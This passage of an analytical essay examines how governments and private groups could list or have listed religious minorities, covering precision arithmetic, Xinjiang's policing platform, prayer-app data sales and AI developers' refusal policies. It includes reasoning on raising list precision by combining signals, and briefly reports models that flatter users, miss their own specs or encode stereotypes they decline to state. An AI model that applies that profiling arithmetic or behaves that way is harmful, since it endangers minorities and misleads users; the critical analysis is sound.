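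The classifiers scored about 0.25 higher for gender and for age than a rule that always guesses the same group. When two groups are equal in size, that rule scores 0.33, so the classifiers would score about 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. Agarwalla and Sayer also chose the forums and traits that had looked most promising in earlier runs, which tends to inflate the results. Their evidence shows that single comments contain a little information about who wrote them, but not that anyone could reliably identify a group by its style.

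One experiment with language models did deal with religious belief itself. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) used votes from Debate.org, where people argued about topics from chess to the existence of God and voted for the side they agreed with. Nine fairly small models had to predict the latest fifth of each person's votes, which had been held back, for 5,775 users. The votes are people's own statements, and some are as direct as agreeing or disagreeing that "There is a god".

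The models predicted opinions about religion better than opinions on any other subject. To see why, Malone and colleagues varied the information each model received about the user. Without any, the models averaged a macro F1 of 50.5 per cent across all subjects, which is about chance. With both the user's profile and earlier votes, they averaged 57.8 per cent, and the best model reached 63.5. On religious questions, most of the gain came from the profile.

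But the profile included the user's declared religion. A model given "agnostic" that predicts the user will deny needing God to explain the universe is inferring an opinion from a stated religion, and the earlier votes could reveal the answer just as plainly. Attribute inference has to work in the other direction, from ordinary data to religion. Still, the modest averages show that even with declared religion, politics and past opinions, the models often had trouble predicting a person's next opinion, though larger models might do better.

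## Calculations: what a list made by inference would contain

The contents of a list covering a whole country depend on how rare the group is, as well as on the program's accuracy in a test. In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, a religious minority of 100,000 would make up 1 per cent of the population. Several American faiths are about that small. The Week's *US Christianity's long decline has halted, Pew finds* reports a survey of 36,908 people in which 1.7 per cent identified as Jewish, 1.2 per cent as Muslim, 1.1 per cent as Buddhist and 0.9 per cent as Hindu.

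Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of the 100,000 people in the minority and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9.9 million. Its list contains 90,000 members of the minority and 495,000 other people. Its precision, the share of listed people who belong to the minority, is 15.4 per cent.

Finding more of the members would hardly improve precision. A program that found all 100,000 would still have a precision of only 16.8 per cent. Reducing the number of outsiders wrongly flagged helps much more. If the program wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of outsiders, the list has 9,900 wrong names and a precision of 90.1 per cent.

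A persecutor could also combine two signals, such as name and phone location, and list only the people whom both flag. If each signal is as accurate as the 5 per cent program and their errors are unrelated, the two together flag 81 per cent of members and 0.25 per cent of outsiders, and 76.6 per cent of the people listed are members. Listing everyone whom either signal flags misses only 1,000 members but wrongly includes nearly a million outsiders.

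| Hypothetical method | Members listed | Members missed | Others wrongly listed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 5% wrong flags | 90,000 | 10,000 | 495,000 | 15.4% |
| One signal, 0.1% wrong flags | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 90.1% |
| Two independent signals, both required | 81,000 | 19,000 | 24,750 | 76.6% |
| Two independent signals, either enough | 99,000 | 1,000 | 965,250 | 9.3% |
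| Two signals that share some mistakes, both required | 81,000 | 19,000 | 99,000 | 45.0% |

### Odds, and signals that share their mistakes

Odds make it easier to see why a second signal raises precision so much. The odds that a randomly chosen resident is a member are 1 to 99. The 5 per cent program flags members 18 times as often as outsiders (90 per cent against 5), which gives it a likelihood ratio of 18. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) explains that a flag multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio. The new odds are 18 to 99, or a 15.4 per cent chance of membership. An independent second flag multiplies them by 18 again, to 324 to 99, or 76.6 per cent. A third would raise precision to 98.3 per cent, though only 72,900 members would trigger all three.

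This multiplication works only if the signals' errors are unrelated, which is rarely true in practice. If the signals are surnames and shopping, the woman in Munich whose surname misleads strangers may also buy her olives from a Turkish grocer whose other customers are mostly Muslim, so both signals are wrong for the same reason. If shopping wrongly flags a fifth of the outsiders already wrongly flagged by surname, instead of a twentieth, precision drops from 76.6 to 45 per cent. If it flags exactly the same people as surnames do, it adds no information.

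Repeating one observation has the same weakness. Finding a phone at a mosque every Friday for a year does not provide 52 separate pieces of evidence, because a caretaker's phone would be there just as often. Pollanen estimates that 365 daily observations of a pattern that persists for about a month provide about as much evidence as six independent ones. The estimate is a rough approximation, but such observations do provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

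Even so, a religious minority is much easier to list than the people security services usually look for. European airlines pass booking data to police units, whose software searches them for terrorists and other serious criminals. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that even if this system were right 99.9 per cent of the time, it would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year. The hypothetical list has the same 0.1 per cent rate of wrong flags but is 90 per cent correct, because one resident in a hundred belongs to the minority, while hardly any air passengers are terrorists.

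Pollanen's main example gives a very different result when the target is a minority rather than a handful of terrorists. A system watches 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person half a per cent of the time, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>, but because any 15 will do, the system flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. In a hunt for a handful of terrorists, those 226 would far outnumber the real ones. At the same rate, the hypothetical country's list would have about 2,240 wrong names, and if the system also found 90 per cent of the minority, its precision would be 97.6 per cent. That 90 per cent is a guess, because Pollanen's calculation covers only the innocent. Correlated indicators would make the result worse.

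Small-area counts would help a persecutor further. Suppose half the minority lives in a few districts with 250,000 residents in all, so that one resident in five is a member. Running the 5 per cent program only there would list 45,000 members and 10,000 others, a precision of 81.8 per cent. The persecutor could use the same software and would need only totals like those the US Census Bureau supplied in 1942. The 81.8 per cent is somewhat optimistic, because the minority's neighbours use the same shops and streets and so are harder to tell apart from members. If the program wrongly flagged 20 per cent of outsiders in those districts, precision would be 52.9 per cent.

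### What the mistakes would mean

Only 15.4 per cent of the people on the list belong to the minority, but the list narrows a search from 10 million people to 585,000 and misses only a tenth of the minority. Officials who can check names easily would find that worthwhile. European passenger screening already produces a similar share of false matches. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, a commentary by a network of digital rights groups, cites the European Commission's assessment that five out of six people flagged by the automated analysis were falsely identified. The court let the screening continue, on condition that a person reviews each match.

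Wrong names on the list might, however, give some of the people correctly listed time to escape, because the police would have to check every name. In July 1942 the Paris police sent out 1,600 teams. If the hypothetical country had as many, and each team made ten visits a day, they would need about 37 days to check 585,000 names, but only about six to check the 99,900 names on the list with 0.1 per cent wrong flags. In Norway and Denmark, a warning of a few hours or days was enough for many Jews to escape.

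The delay matters much less if the punishment does not require a visit. A government could have banks freeze every listed account overnight, or refuse everyone on the list a passport. It could also make the listed people prove that they do not belong to the group, as German civil servants had to from 1933. A militia that wants to frighten a minority has an even easier task, because many programs give each person a score and it could target only the few hundred people with the highest scores.

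The 495,000 people wrongly listed would outnumber the whole minority by five to one, and some outsiders would be much more likely to be listed than others. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods have 100,000 innocent residents each, but residents of the second match each indicator four times as often as residents of the first. A rule that flags anyone with at least three matches out of 100 indicators flags about 1,400 people in the first neighbourhood and 32,300 in the second. In a search for a religious minority, the outsiders with the most matches would be those who live among its members, have married into their families or have left the faith. Some would probably respond by avoiding the minority's shops and friends, which would isolate its members even before any arrests.

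Wernick and colleagues give some reason to doubt that so many mistakes would provoke public opposition. They surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about the screening of travellers and estimated that people would accept a wrong-flag rate of 14.7 per cent for air travel and 9.7 per cent for sea travel for the sake of safety. In the hypothetical country, 14.7 per cent would be nearly 1.5 million people. Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, and the survey asked about security, not religion. But the researchers also suspect that people have trouble taking account of harm to other people's privacy, and a government could easily present a search for a religious minority as a security measure.

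Members whom the program misses are safer than those it lists, but they cannot know they were missed, whereas a Dutch Jew in 1941 knew whether he had sent in the registration form. In the hypothetical country, all 100,000 members, including the 10,000 the program missed, would have to behave as if they were on the list. A later run with new data might also find some of the 10,000.

### A register and an inferred list compared

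A register covers the people its keepers managed to record. If the hypothetical country had a register as incomplete as the wartime association in Belgium, it would hold about 67,000 members and, if its entries were accurate, few outsiders. The 5 per cent program finds more members, including people who have never told an official anything, but it also wrongly identifies 495,000 outsiders as members. Running it on everyone the register leaves out would find another 30,000 members, but only 5.7 per cent of the new names would be members. A persecutor would do better to use the register's entries to train a more precise program.

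Profiling on this scale used to be too expensive. In *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey of the risks of language models, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how profiling people from untidy data once took too much expertise to do on a large scale, and argue that automation has removed that obstacle. Chen and colleagues found that a model could profile Facebook users from their advertisements 52 times faster than human analysts and at 1/223 of the cost. At AutoProfiler's measured rate of 59 cents and 30 seconds per person, profiling 10 million people would cost $5.9 million and take 1,000 copies working in parallel three and a half days. Classifying names alone would take one computer a few minutes. By contrast, Germany's Volkskartei still occupied about 3,000 staff in 1943.

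A list that is inexpensive to make may still be inaccurate. Du and colleagues expect most inference methods to perform much worse on raw posts than on the selected material used in experiments. They also point out that no agreed benchmark exists, partly because building one would require a large collection of real people's posts labelled with their sensitive traits.

Addresses in a register go out of date unless people report their moves or officials chase them, as the Dutch inspectorate did. An inferred list can change with every purchase or phone record. Chen and colleagues argue that short observation is enough, though their results for single browsing sessions were weak. They also argue that a browser add-on such as a coupon finder could collect the advertisements unnoticed, because it already has permission to read web pages. A drawback for a persecutor is that people may drop off a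 constantly updated list when their habits change.

The Dutch register needed the cooperation of 1,050 municipalities and of nearly every Jewish household. Any of them could have refused, though hardly anyone did. An inferred list needs a few technicians and access to data that a government can demand from phone companies and shops. It requires no public order, so the minority gets no warning. In 1940, French Jews at least learned from the registration notices that the authorities were counting them. Police or militiamen would still have to carry out the arrests.

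Registers reach further into the past than inferred lists. In Nazi Germany, for example, baptismal books documented people's grandparents. Phone records and posts describe the person who made them and rarely go back more than two decades. A surname gives some information about descent, but usually only on the father's side. Destroying a register can remove information for good, but anyone who still has the underlying data can make an inferred list again. Better models may also find clues in old posts that today's models miss.

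Finally, people can dispute a register entry with documents, because it is a definite claim. The German administration in the Netherlands ruled on doubtful cases of ancestry. An inferred score is based on a person's resemblance to other people, so no certificate can directly refute it, and the method may be secret. Wernick and colleagues explain that Finnish travellers can ask what data the police hold about them, but the law keeps the workings of the screening software confidential. The EU's highest court has ruled out self-learning systems so opaque that passengers could not effectively challenge the result. A persecuting government would ignore such a ruling. The people it wrongly listed would probably try to clear their names with baptismal certificates or letters from congregations, and the government would acquire a new religious register by collecting these.

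### How some people's disclosures expose others

Keeping quiet about one's religion protects a person less if enough other people disclose theirs. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Communications of the ACM), where the minority is the small group of people who agree to disclose something. Their example is the American retailer Target, which identified how the purchases of customers who had used its baby-shower registry differed from those of other shoppers. It then searched everyone else's purchases for the same pattern to find women who were probably pregnant but had not told the company.

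Mühlhoff, in *The Predictive Privacy Project*, applies the argument to a hypothetical case at Facebook. If 5 per cent of its 2.8 billion users stated some trait on their profiles, the company would have 140 million examples from which to learn how that trait relates to Likes, and could then classify almost everyone else. In *Predictive privacy* (2023), Mühlhoff argues that such a prediction violates a person's privacy even though nobody has stolen data or broken a promise of anonymity. The programs that classify South Asian names already work this way. They learn from one survey and then label millions of other households.

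In the hypothetical country, suppose that 5 per cent of the minority, or 5,000 people, state their religion online, as do 5 per cent of everybody else. A program can compare the two groups and apply what it learns to the other 95,000 members of the minority. The majority's statements help expose the minority, because the program also needs examples of people who do not belong to it. If one of the 5,000 deletes her profile, 4,999 remain and the program works as well as before. To make a difference, thousands of people would have to keep quiet together, including many who feel they have nothing to fear.

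Friendships can also reveal a person's traits. MPI-SWS's *Understanding privacy leakage via the social network* describes a 2010 project in which researchers studied two online networks and inferred some traits with high accuracy after learning them for as few as 20 per cent of users. The method worked because people who share a trait tend to be friends and to form dense groups. The project page mentions location, interests and schools, not religion, but members of a congregation often know one another too.

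The argument depends on how representative the sample is, since Barocas and Nissenbaum state that withholding consent loses its value as the people who consent become more representative. People who announce their faith online may be more devout, younger or more urban than those who don't. A program trained on them would find mostly people who live as they do, and might miss a believer who prays at home and has an ordinary name. Persecution would make the sample even less representative, because frightened people would stop posting. But a persecutor could train the program on statements and records from before the danger began, when the other 95,000 had no reason to hide their habits.

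## Observed systems that sort people by religion today

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, used software to choose which Muslims to detain. Unlike the persecutor in the hypothetical country, they did not have to find a scattered minority. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in the region, and Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnic group. In Karakax, a county in the south, 98 per cent of residents in 2017 were Uyghurs.

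### Xinjiang's policing platform

Since late 2016 the Chinese government has held Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps without trial, up to a million at one time according to estimates in Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*. Officials picked many of the detainees with the help of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that collects data on everyone in Xinjiang and alerts officials to people it flags as suspicious. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app officials use to access the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it.

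Officials visit homes or stop people in the street and enter what they learn into the platform, from height and blood type to religious and political status. The platform stores this under the person's identity number and adds data from checkpoints, cameras, petrol stations, electricity meters and devices that detect nearby phones. When it flags something as irregular, it sends an officer an "investigative mission". The officer questions the person, picks an explanation from a menu and reports whether the police should look further.

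Most of the triggers are unrelated to religion, such as a phone that has gone silent, someone refuelling a car registered to another person, a long stay abroad, or unusual use of electricity, which the officer can attribute to renovation or farming. Officers also check for 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. A relative's new phone number can be enough to prompt a visit. Others are religious, such as preaching the Quran without permission or giving money to a mosque. The code also contains a mock alert about an invented man who repeatedly appears in inappropriate places and shows "strong religiousness".

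The Chinese authorities advertise the platform as precise and predictive, but Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to follow simple rules, such as prompting an investigation when a driver is not the vehicle's registered owner.

Visiting officials collected much of the religious information by hand. *The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) describes a spreadsheet that one township filled in for this work. It had fields for people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca, men who used to wear long beards, women who used to wear veils, and the number of religious books in the village. Another part sorted residents into "focus", "average" and "trustworthy" people. The officials entered what they learned into the platform and often had to investigate the people it then flagged.

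The arrangement uses its registers of ethnicity and religious practice, along with ordinary behaviour, to infer whether someone is loyal to the Communist Party, but it does not need to infer who is a Muslim.

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) cites government reports that officials also used the platform's data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sends Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that the state-owned company behind the platform built another in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, where many Hui Muslims live. It is unclear how the police there use it.

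### Reasons for detention in two leaked lists

Two leaked spreadsheets record officials' reasons for detaining particular people. An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent the first, the Aksu List, to Radio Free Asia, the US-funded broadcaster that published *China Big Data Program Identifies Uyghurs for 'Arbitrary' Detention*. Radio Free Asia passed the list to Human Rights Watch. The second, the Karakax List, reached Zenz and several news organisations through Uyghurs living abroad.

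| | Aksu List | Karakax List |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the file | late 2018 | about June 2019 |
| Detainees | over 2,000 | 311 main entries, and 173 others with a stated reason |
| Why they are on this list | the platform had apparently flagged them | the main entries all have a relative who went abroad and did not return |
| Women | about half | one in ten |
| Reasons counted | about 10 per cent detained for "terrorism" or "extremism" | 24 per cent labelled "untrustworthy" |

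Of the roughly 200 people in the Aksu List's terrorism and extremism group, about one in five had downloaded or shared forbidden material. The rest were related to someone who had done so or whom the police had detained on such grounds. The list contains no allegation that any of them committed or planned violence. Elsewhere, the listed reasons include studying the Quran in the mid-1980s, staying overnight in another Xinjiang city in 2013, and being born after 1980. One woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T., had received four phone calls from a foreign number, and when Human Rights Watch called it, they reached her sister.

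The Karakax List contains more about religion. For each main entry, officials described the person's family, neighbours and "religious inheritance circle" (the people, usually older relatives, who had taught that person about Islam). Human Rights Watch (2020) quotes "He prayed after each meal" as one of the reasons for detention. Practising Islam was the second most common reason, according to The China Project's *New leaks show how China targeted Muslims for internment*, and a Uyghur activist who checked names in the file found only three cases related to separatism.

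Officials labelled 116 of the 484 people "untrustworthy", and for 88 of them gave effectively no other reason. Most of these labels included a decade of birth, as in "untrustworthy person born in the 1990s". Officials detained one such person on a guess, then recorded in the verdict that the person had no extreme religious thinking.

Arrest quotas may have mattered more than the accuracy of the alerts. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that after the authorities set quotas, he and his colleagues arrested people at random, including drunks and people who argued with their neighbours, and called them extremists. He said that later, worn out by the number of alerts, they asked leading questions and entered whatever answer would close the case. Human review is a common safeguard against automated mistakes, but these officials added mistakes of their own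 and later stopped checking the alerts properly.

### How far the Xinjiang evidence reaches

Human Rights Watch had no password for the app and did not connect to the platform's servers, so it examined the app that officials use but not the central software. The app dates from November 2017. The two companies that built the system did not answer a letter from Human Rights Watch.

Neither spreadsheet has a stamp or signature. Zenz therefore compared the Karakax List with other government files and with a facial recognition company's database that had been left unsecured online, and matched 337 people. He calculates that the odds of matching so many real identity numbers by chance are less than 1 in 10<sup>419</sup>. This rules out invented numbers, but a forger could have used a genuine list of residents. Zenz acknowledges this and argues that such a forger would also have needed detailed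 inside knowledge of the campaign. He also used satellite images to locate three of the four camps named in the file.

Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names on the Aksu List as those of close relatives. Human Rights Watch found 14 of the list's 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the messaging service WeChat, mostly under profiles that fitted Uyghurs from Aksu. A search of court verdicts for 20 people with recorded crimes found nothing, though the database is far from complete.

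The Chinese government rejects the Karakax List. *Officials* (Cui and Mao, 2020), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, quotes the head of the county, who called the list a fabrication by separatists. He said that most of the 311 people had been living and working normally, that very few had attended "vocational" centres, and that only 19 had contacts overseas. He thus treated most of the people on the list as real residents, so the dispute is about what happened to them. In a report carried by the American station KVIA, CNN said it was not invited to his press conference and received no reply to its questions. Former detainees interviewed for Amnesty International's *Reasons for detention* gave reasons for their detention broadly like those in both lists.

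The lists are good evidence of what officials wrote down, but the official's account of quotas suggests that some reasons were excuses found afterwards. The lists contain only detainees and their relatives and neighbours. They do not show how many people the platform flagged but the police left alone, or how many people who prayed at home it missed, so nobody can calculate the platform's precision or recall. The share of women differs so much between the two lists that neither represents the region.

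Newer evidence is mostly indirect. ChinaFile's *Return of the Pekingologist* (2026) reports that data security laws now treat routine research inside China as possible espionage. Kondi's *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026) instead used procurement records to trace the suppliers of surveillance equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Tatlow and Feng's *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (2026) reports that there are more than 300,000 of these records. They show what the state meant to buy, but not whom officials flagged with it. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) says the repression is a decade old and amounts to crimes against humanity.

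### Pakistan and India

Pakistan keeps a religious register. Its constitution has classed Ahmadis as non-Muslims since 1974, although they consider themselves Muslims. Citizens who want a passport that describes them as Muslim must sign a declaration that the founder of the Ahmadi movement was an impostor and that his followers are not Muslims. Pakistan put voters of all faiths on a joint electoral roll in 2002, but an order that year kept Ahmadis on a separate list. A voter listed as Muslim whose entry is challenged must sign a similar declaration or be moved to the list of non-Muslims.

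The evidence is Pakistan's law and official forms, which the government does not hide and defends as following from the constitution. Like the Dutch registration of 1941, the method relies on people's own signatures, but it asks everyone else to disown the minority. The 2018 roll had about 167,000 Ahmadi voters. Many Ahmadis stay off it and do not vote, because registering would mean accepting that they are not Muslims. If Pakistan has half a million Ahmadis, a figure within the range that community representatives give, the roll contains about a third of them.

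A new request for data in India may lead officials to infer people's religion. In May 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs set up a committee to study illegal immigration and what it calls abnormal population changes. The committee, led by the retired judge Prakash Prabhakar Naolekar, has asked the states for 15 years of data by religion, according to Mathrubhumi's *Centre Seeks Religious Data from States on Illegal Immigration Study* (2026). Mujtaba's *Modi govt's committee on demographic changes is a threat to India* (2026) lists births, school enrolment, vehicle registrations, property sales and the religious buildings in each district among the subjects covered.

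Mujtaba, a journalist who opposes the committee, writes that the states keep no such records by religion. That claim is too broad, because India's standard form for reporting a birth asks about the family's religion, and school returns count pupils from religious minorities. The claim is much more plausible for vehicles and property. To answer the questions about those, a state would have to ask millions of owners their religion or guess it from their names, as the program that labelled households in Uttar Pradesh did.

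The committee has asked for totals, not names. But a state that gets its total by classifying names also creates a file of classified names, which remains unless somebody deletes it. Neither account reports that any state has produced a total this way.

### The United States after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government used nationality as a proxy for religion. From late 2002, it ordered men and boys aged 16 or over from 25 countries to report to immigration offices if they were in the United States on temporary visas. Officials there fingerprinted, photographed and questioned them. Nearly all the countries were mostly Muslim, with North Korea the clearest exception. The rule covered Iranian Jews and Egyptian Christians but not Muslims from India, France or Britain.

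About 83,000 people registered inside the country. Officials linked 11 registrants to terrorism, but no known terrorism conviction followed. The government began deportation proceedings against more than 13,000 people, most of whom had come forward to obey the order. The Department of Homeland Security stopped requiring registration in 2011, explaining that newer systems already collected the same information on travellers, and abolished the rules in December 2016. The program produced a poor list of Muslims and identified almost no terrorists, but it was an efficient way to find people with visa problems.

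The New York Police Department's Demographics Unit mapped places by sending plainclothes officers into cafés, bookshops and grocers to note who went there and what they talked about. The Associated Press exposed the unit in 2011 from internal police documents, which listed 28 "ancestries of interest", nearly all from countries with many Muslims. Ancestry was a poor proxy for religion, and the police corrected for this. Most Syrians in the city were Jewish, so the report on Syrians concentrated on the smaller Muslim community, and the one on Egyptians left out Coptic Christians. Officers compiled small-area counts and a directory of Muslim businesses and mosques by inference from ancestry and by direct observation.

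The department also reviewed people who had legally changed their names, and looked more closely at those whose old or new names sounded Arabic. The men who changed their names for safety in Baghdad would have come under this scrutiny if they had done so in New York.

City officials defended the mapping as lawful and said it helped them know where a terrorist from a particular country might try to blend in. In 2012 Thomas Galati, who commanded the department's intelligence division, testified that the unit's work had not produced any leads since he started there in 2006. His testimony is strong evidence because it went against his own department's interest. The department disbanded the unit in 2014.

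### The Middle East Forum's database

Private groups can make lists too. On 10 September 2026 the Middle East Forum, an American think tank that campaigns against Islamism, announced that it would let researchers apply to use a database it had built over 20 years. HuffPost had obtained a copy of the database and was about to publish a story about it.

Middle East Forum's *Why We Map American Islamism* (2026) describes four million data points from tax returns, company registrations, property records, public statements and event appearances. According to Raw Story's *Right-wing group fesses up as report exposes massive secret 'target list'* (2026), a summary of HuffPost's story, the files covered more than 5,500 people and 10,600 organisations when HuffPost reviewed them in 2025. The people listed include the Muslim members of Congress Ilhan Omar, Rashida Tlaib and Andre Carson, and Alexandria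 Ocasio-Cortez, a congresswoman who is not a Muslim and is labelled "Fellow Traveler".

The forum denies that this is a list of Muslims. It compares its work to the Anti-Defamation League's tracking of antisemites, and says it records reformist Muslim organisations as well as radical ones so that universities and agencies know whom they can work with. Critics quoted by HuffPost call it a target list that the government could use. Both descriptions can be true. The forum collected the facts from public records, but "Islamist" and "fellow traveller" are its own judgements, based partly on who shared a stage with whom. The database is therefore part register and part inference, and the inferences are more about ideology and association than faith. It still exposes the people it lists to anyone who takes it for a list of Muslims and their friends.

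The forum takes credit for some official action. It says its mapping found nearly $80 million in health department grants to organisations with ties to designated terrorist groups or foreign extremist movements, and that a federal inquiry into the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, followed. These are the forum's own claims, but they show that a private group can supply names and connections to a government that has no religious register. A federal agency has similarly tried to get the names of Jewish staff from the University of Pennsylvania.

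### Prayer apps and advertising

The user list of an app that announces Muslim prayer times is close to a religious register, because few non-Muslims have a use for the app. In November 2020 the technology site Motherboard reported that Muslim Pro, an app with more than 98 million downloads, was sending its users' locations to the data broker X-Mode. Motherboard had observed the app sending the data from a phone. X-Mode had told the office of Ron Wyden, a US senator, that it sold location data from American phones to military customers through contractors.

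Muslim Pro denied selling personal data to the US military and said it was ending its relationship with X-Mode. Both statements are consistent with Motherboard's findings, because an app's owner may not know who a broker sells the data to. In January 2021 Motherboard reported on a leaked file of precise locations from a second prayer app, Salaat First. The app's developer confirmed that he had sent data to a French broker and said the arrangement had ended.

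The reports show that the data travelled from a prayer app to a broker with military customers. They do not show that anyone in the military asked for data on Muslims or used it against a particular user. But the buyer would not have needed a clever program to find Muslims, because someone who uses a Muslim prayer app is very likely to be Muslim, and a few nights of location data show where that person sleeps. US regulators have since restricted some of this trade.

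Advertising companies sort people by inferred interests. In 2018 José González Cabañas, Ángel Cuevas and Rubén Cuevas, researchers at a Madrid university, estimated that Facebook had assigned at least one potentially sensitive interest, on subjects such as religion, health or sexuality, to 73 per cent of its users in the European Union. Meta has maintained that these interests describe what people click on and not who they are. That is a fair description of the method, but an advertiser who chose "Jewish holidays" was probably trying to reach Jewish people.

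In 2022 Meta banned ad targeting by sensitive categories and removed options such as "Catholic Church". Advertisers can still upload a list of customers and have Facebook find similar people, so a church can use its membership roll without choosing a religious category. Google also bars advertisers from targeting people by religious belief, and since 2024 European Union law has forbidden platforms in general from showing advertisements based on profiling with such data. These changes restrict what advertisers may select, but they do not stop the system from learning that people who respond to one advertisement for halal food also respond to another.

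### What tests miss, and what cases cannot measure

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi could count the Muslims their program missed because they already knew everyone's religion. No such count is possible for the systems in use. Their operators publish at most the number of people they registered or detained, and leaked files include only people someone recorded. Failures are also easier to see than successes. Journalists learned of the New York unit from leaked files and of the prayer apps from careless data handling, and a discreet, accurate system might never be discovered.

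Systems in use show how people behave around them, which tests leave out. An experimenter would not have given the program's users an arrest quota, or measured how many alerts they could face before they began inventing answers. A system's precision in a test predicts harm only if the people who receive its results care about precision. The registration of 2002 had a very low yield of terrorists but still led to thousands of deportation cases, because the officials who held the list had another use for it.

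The targets also change their behaviour. Former residents of Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that nobody knew exactly which phone content the police forbade, so they avoided saying anything of substance to their relatives. A program trained on their earlier messages would have less to analyse, but the government would still have silenced them.

Language models rarely appear in these cases, and there is no evidence that a government in any of them used one to find believers it did not already know about. Some people have asked chatbots for help designing such tools, and Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) relays the AI company Anthropic's disclosure that a suspected Chinese government-aligned intelligence operation misused its Claude models from December 2025. Xinjiang's police relied on if-then rules and home visits. They could send 200,000 officials into villages,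 and a government with fewer officials would have more reason to use a model.

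## Evidence on refusal: models and companies that decline to infer religion

A government that used a commercial language model to sort people by religion would usually break the supplier's rules. The supplier can train the model to decline such requests and can close the customer's account. Engineers can also refuse to build the system.

### What the developers forbid

OpenAI has the broadest rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from classifying people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data (body measurements, such as a facial image), "including social scoring, profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". OpenAI does not list the attributes, but religion is on nearly every legal list of sensitive data. Because the rule includes behaviour as well as biometric data, it should cover guesses about religion from posts, purchases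 and movements.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, names religion but in a narrower rule. Its *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Customers may not use Claude in any system that sorts people by biometric data to infer their "religious or philosophical beliefs". Surnames and blog posts are not biometric data, so only other clauses could cover them. Customers may not track people without their consent through their movements, online activities or associations, and may not compile dossiers in order to harass, watch or harm someone. For agents, models that carry out a series of tasks on their own, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also rules out collecting personal information to build profiles based on "protected attributes". Typing in one stranger's surname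 and asking for the likely religion would not clearly break any of these rules, but setting an agent to do it for a whole town would.

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, was more explicit. A 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* barred customers from inferring religion and other listed attributes. The clause made exceptions for hair colour and "mouth state", so it was probably written with faces in mind. Google's rules are the loosest on this point. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent but does not mention inferring traits, and Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

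Governments, the kind of customer most able to persecute people, can negotiate some exceptions with both companies. OpenAI requires its approval for any police, intelligence or national security use, and may exempt approved partners from some of its other rules. Anthropic may agree to contracts that adapt its limits to a government customer's legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which also sets out how the models themselves should behave, lists "persecution or mass surveillance" among the harms they should never facilitate, whoever is using them. In the same document, OpenAI acknowledged that the models in use did not yet fully match it.

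### Whether the models comply

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on safety testing, with a new model. The card for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that could listen and speak, describes how OpenAI trained it to refuse "ungrounded inference", meaning guesses about a speaker that the sound of a voice cannot support, such as intelligence, criminal history or religious belief. The model could still describe an accent if it hedged. In testing, an early version handled these requests correctly 60 per cent of the time, and the released version 84 per cent.

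The 84 per cent covers all the traits together, so the rate for religion could be higher or lower. GPT-4o did better at declining to identify a speaker by voice. ConductAtlas' *GPT-4o System Card*, a summary of the system card, gives a rise from 83 to 98 per cent. Developers can probably train that refusal more easily because the request is clear-cut. Questions about accent are harder to police because an accent can be a proxy for religion.

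Independent researchers have used photographs to test whether models refuse to infer sexual orientation, which, like religion, a face does not show. For *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), they gave OpenAI's and Google's models a random sample of 150 face pictures. Both models consistently refused to say whether the person in a single picture was gay or straight. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, OpenAI's model refused 91 per cent of the time and Google's 92 per cent.

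The researchers then asked the same models to alter a picture so that the person looked gay or straight, and the models mostly did it. After five tries, one model still refused between 17 and 30 per cent of these requests, depending on the collection of faces, and the other refused almost none. Both evidently encoded a stereotype that they would not state in words. Agarwalla and Sayer similarly argue that a chatbot that avoids a question about its user's age may still have inferred the age from the user's writing. A model that refuses to name someone's religion could likewise still treat people differently because of it, for instance when ranking job applications.

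Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. In *MultiPriv* (2025), a set of privacy tests for models that can read images, a second model marks an answer as a refusal only if it is a clear one. Wrong or irrelevant answers count as compliance. This rule suits a study of persecution fairly well, since a false label can endanger people. But under it, a model that refuses 91 per cent of requests has not necessarily answered the other 9 per cent correctly.

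A written rule is weak evidence of what a model will do. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' own statements about how models should behave, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged this.

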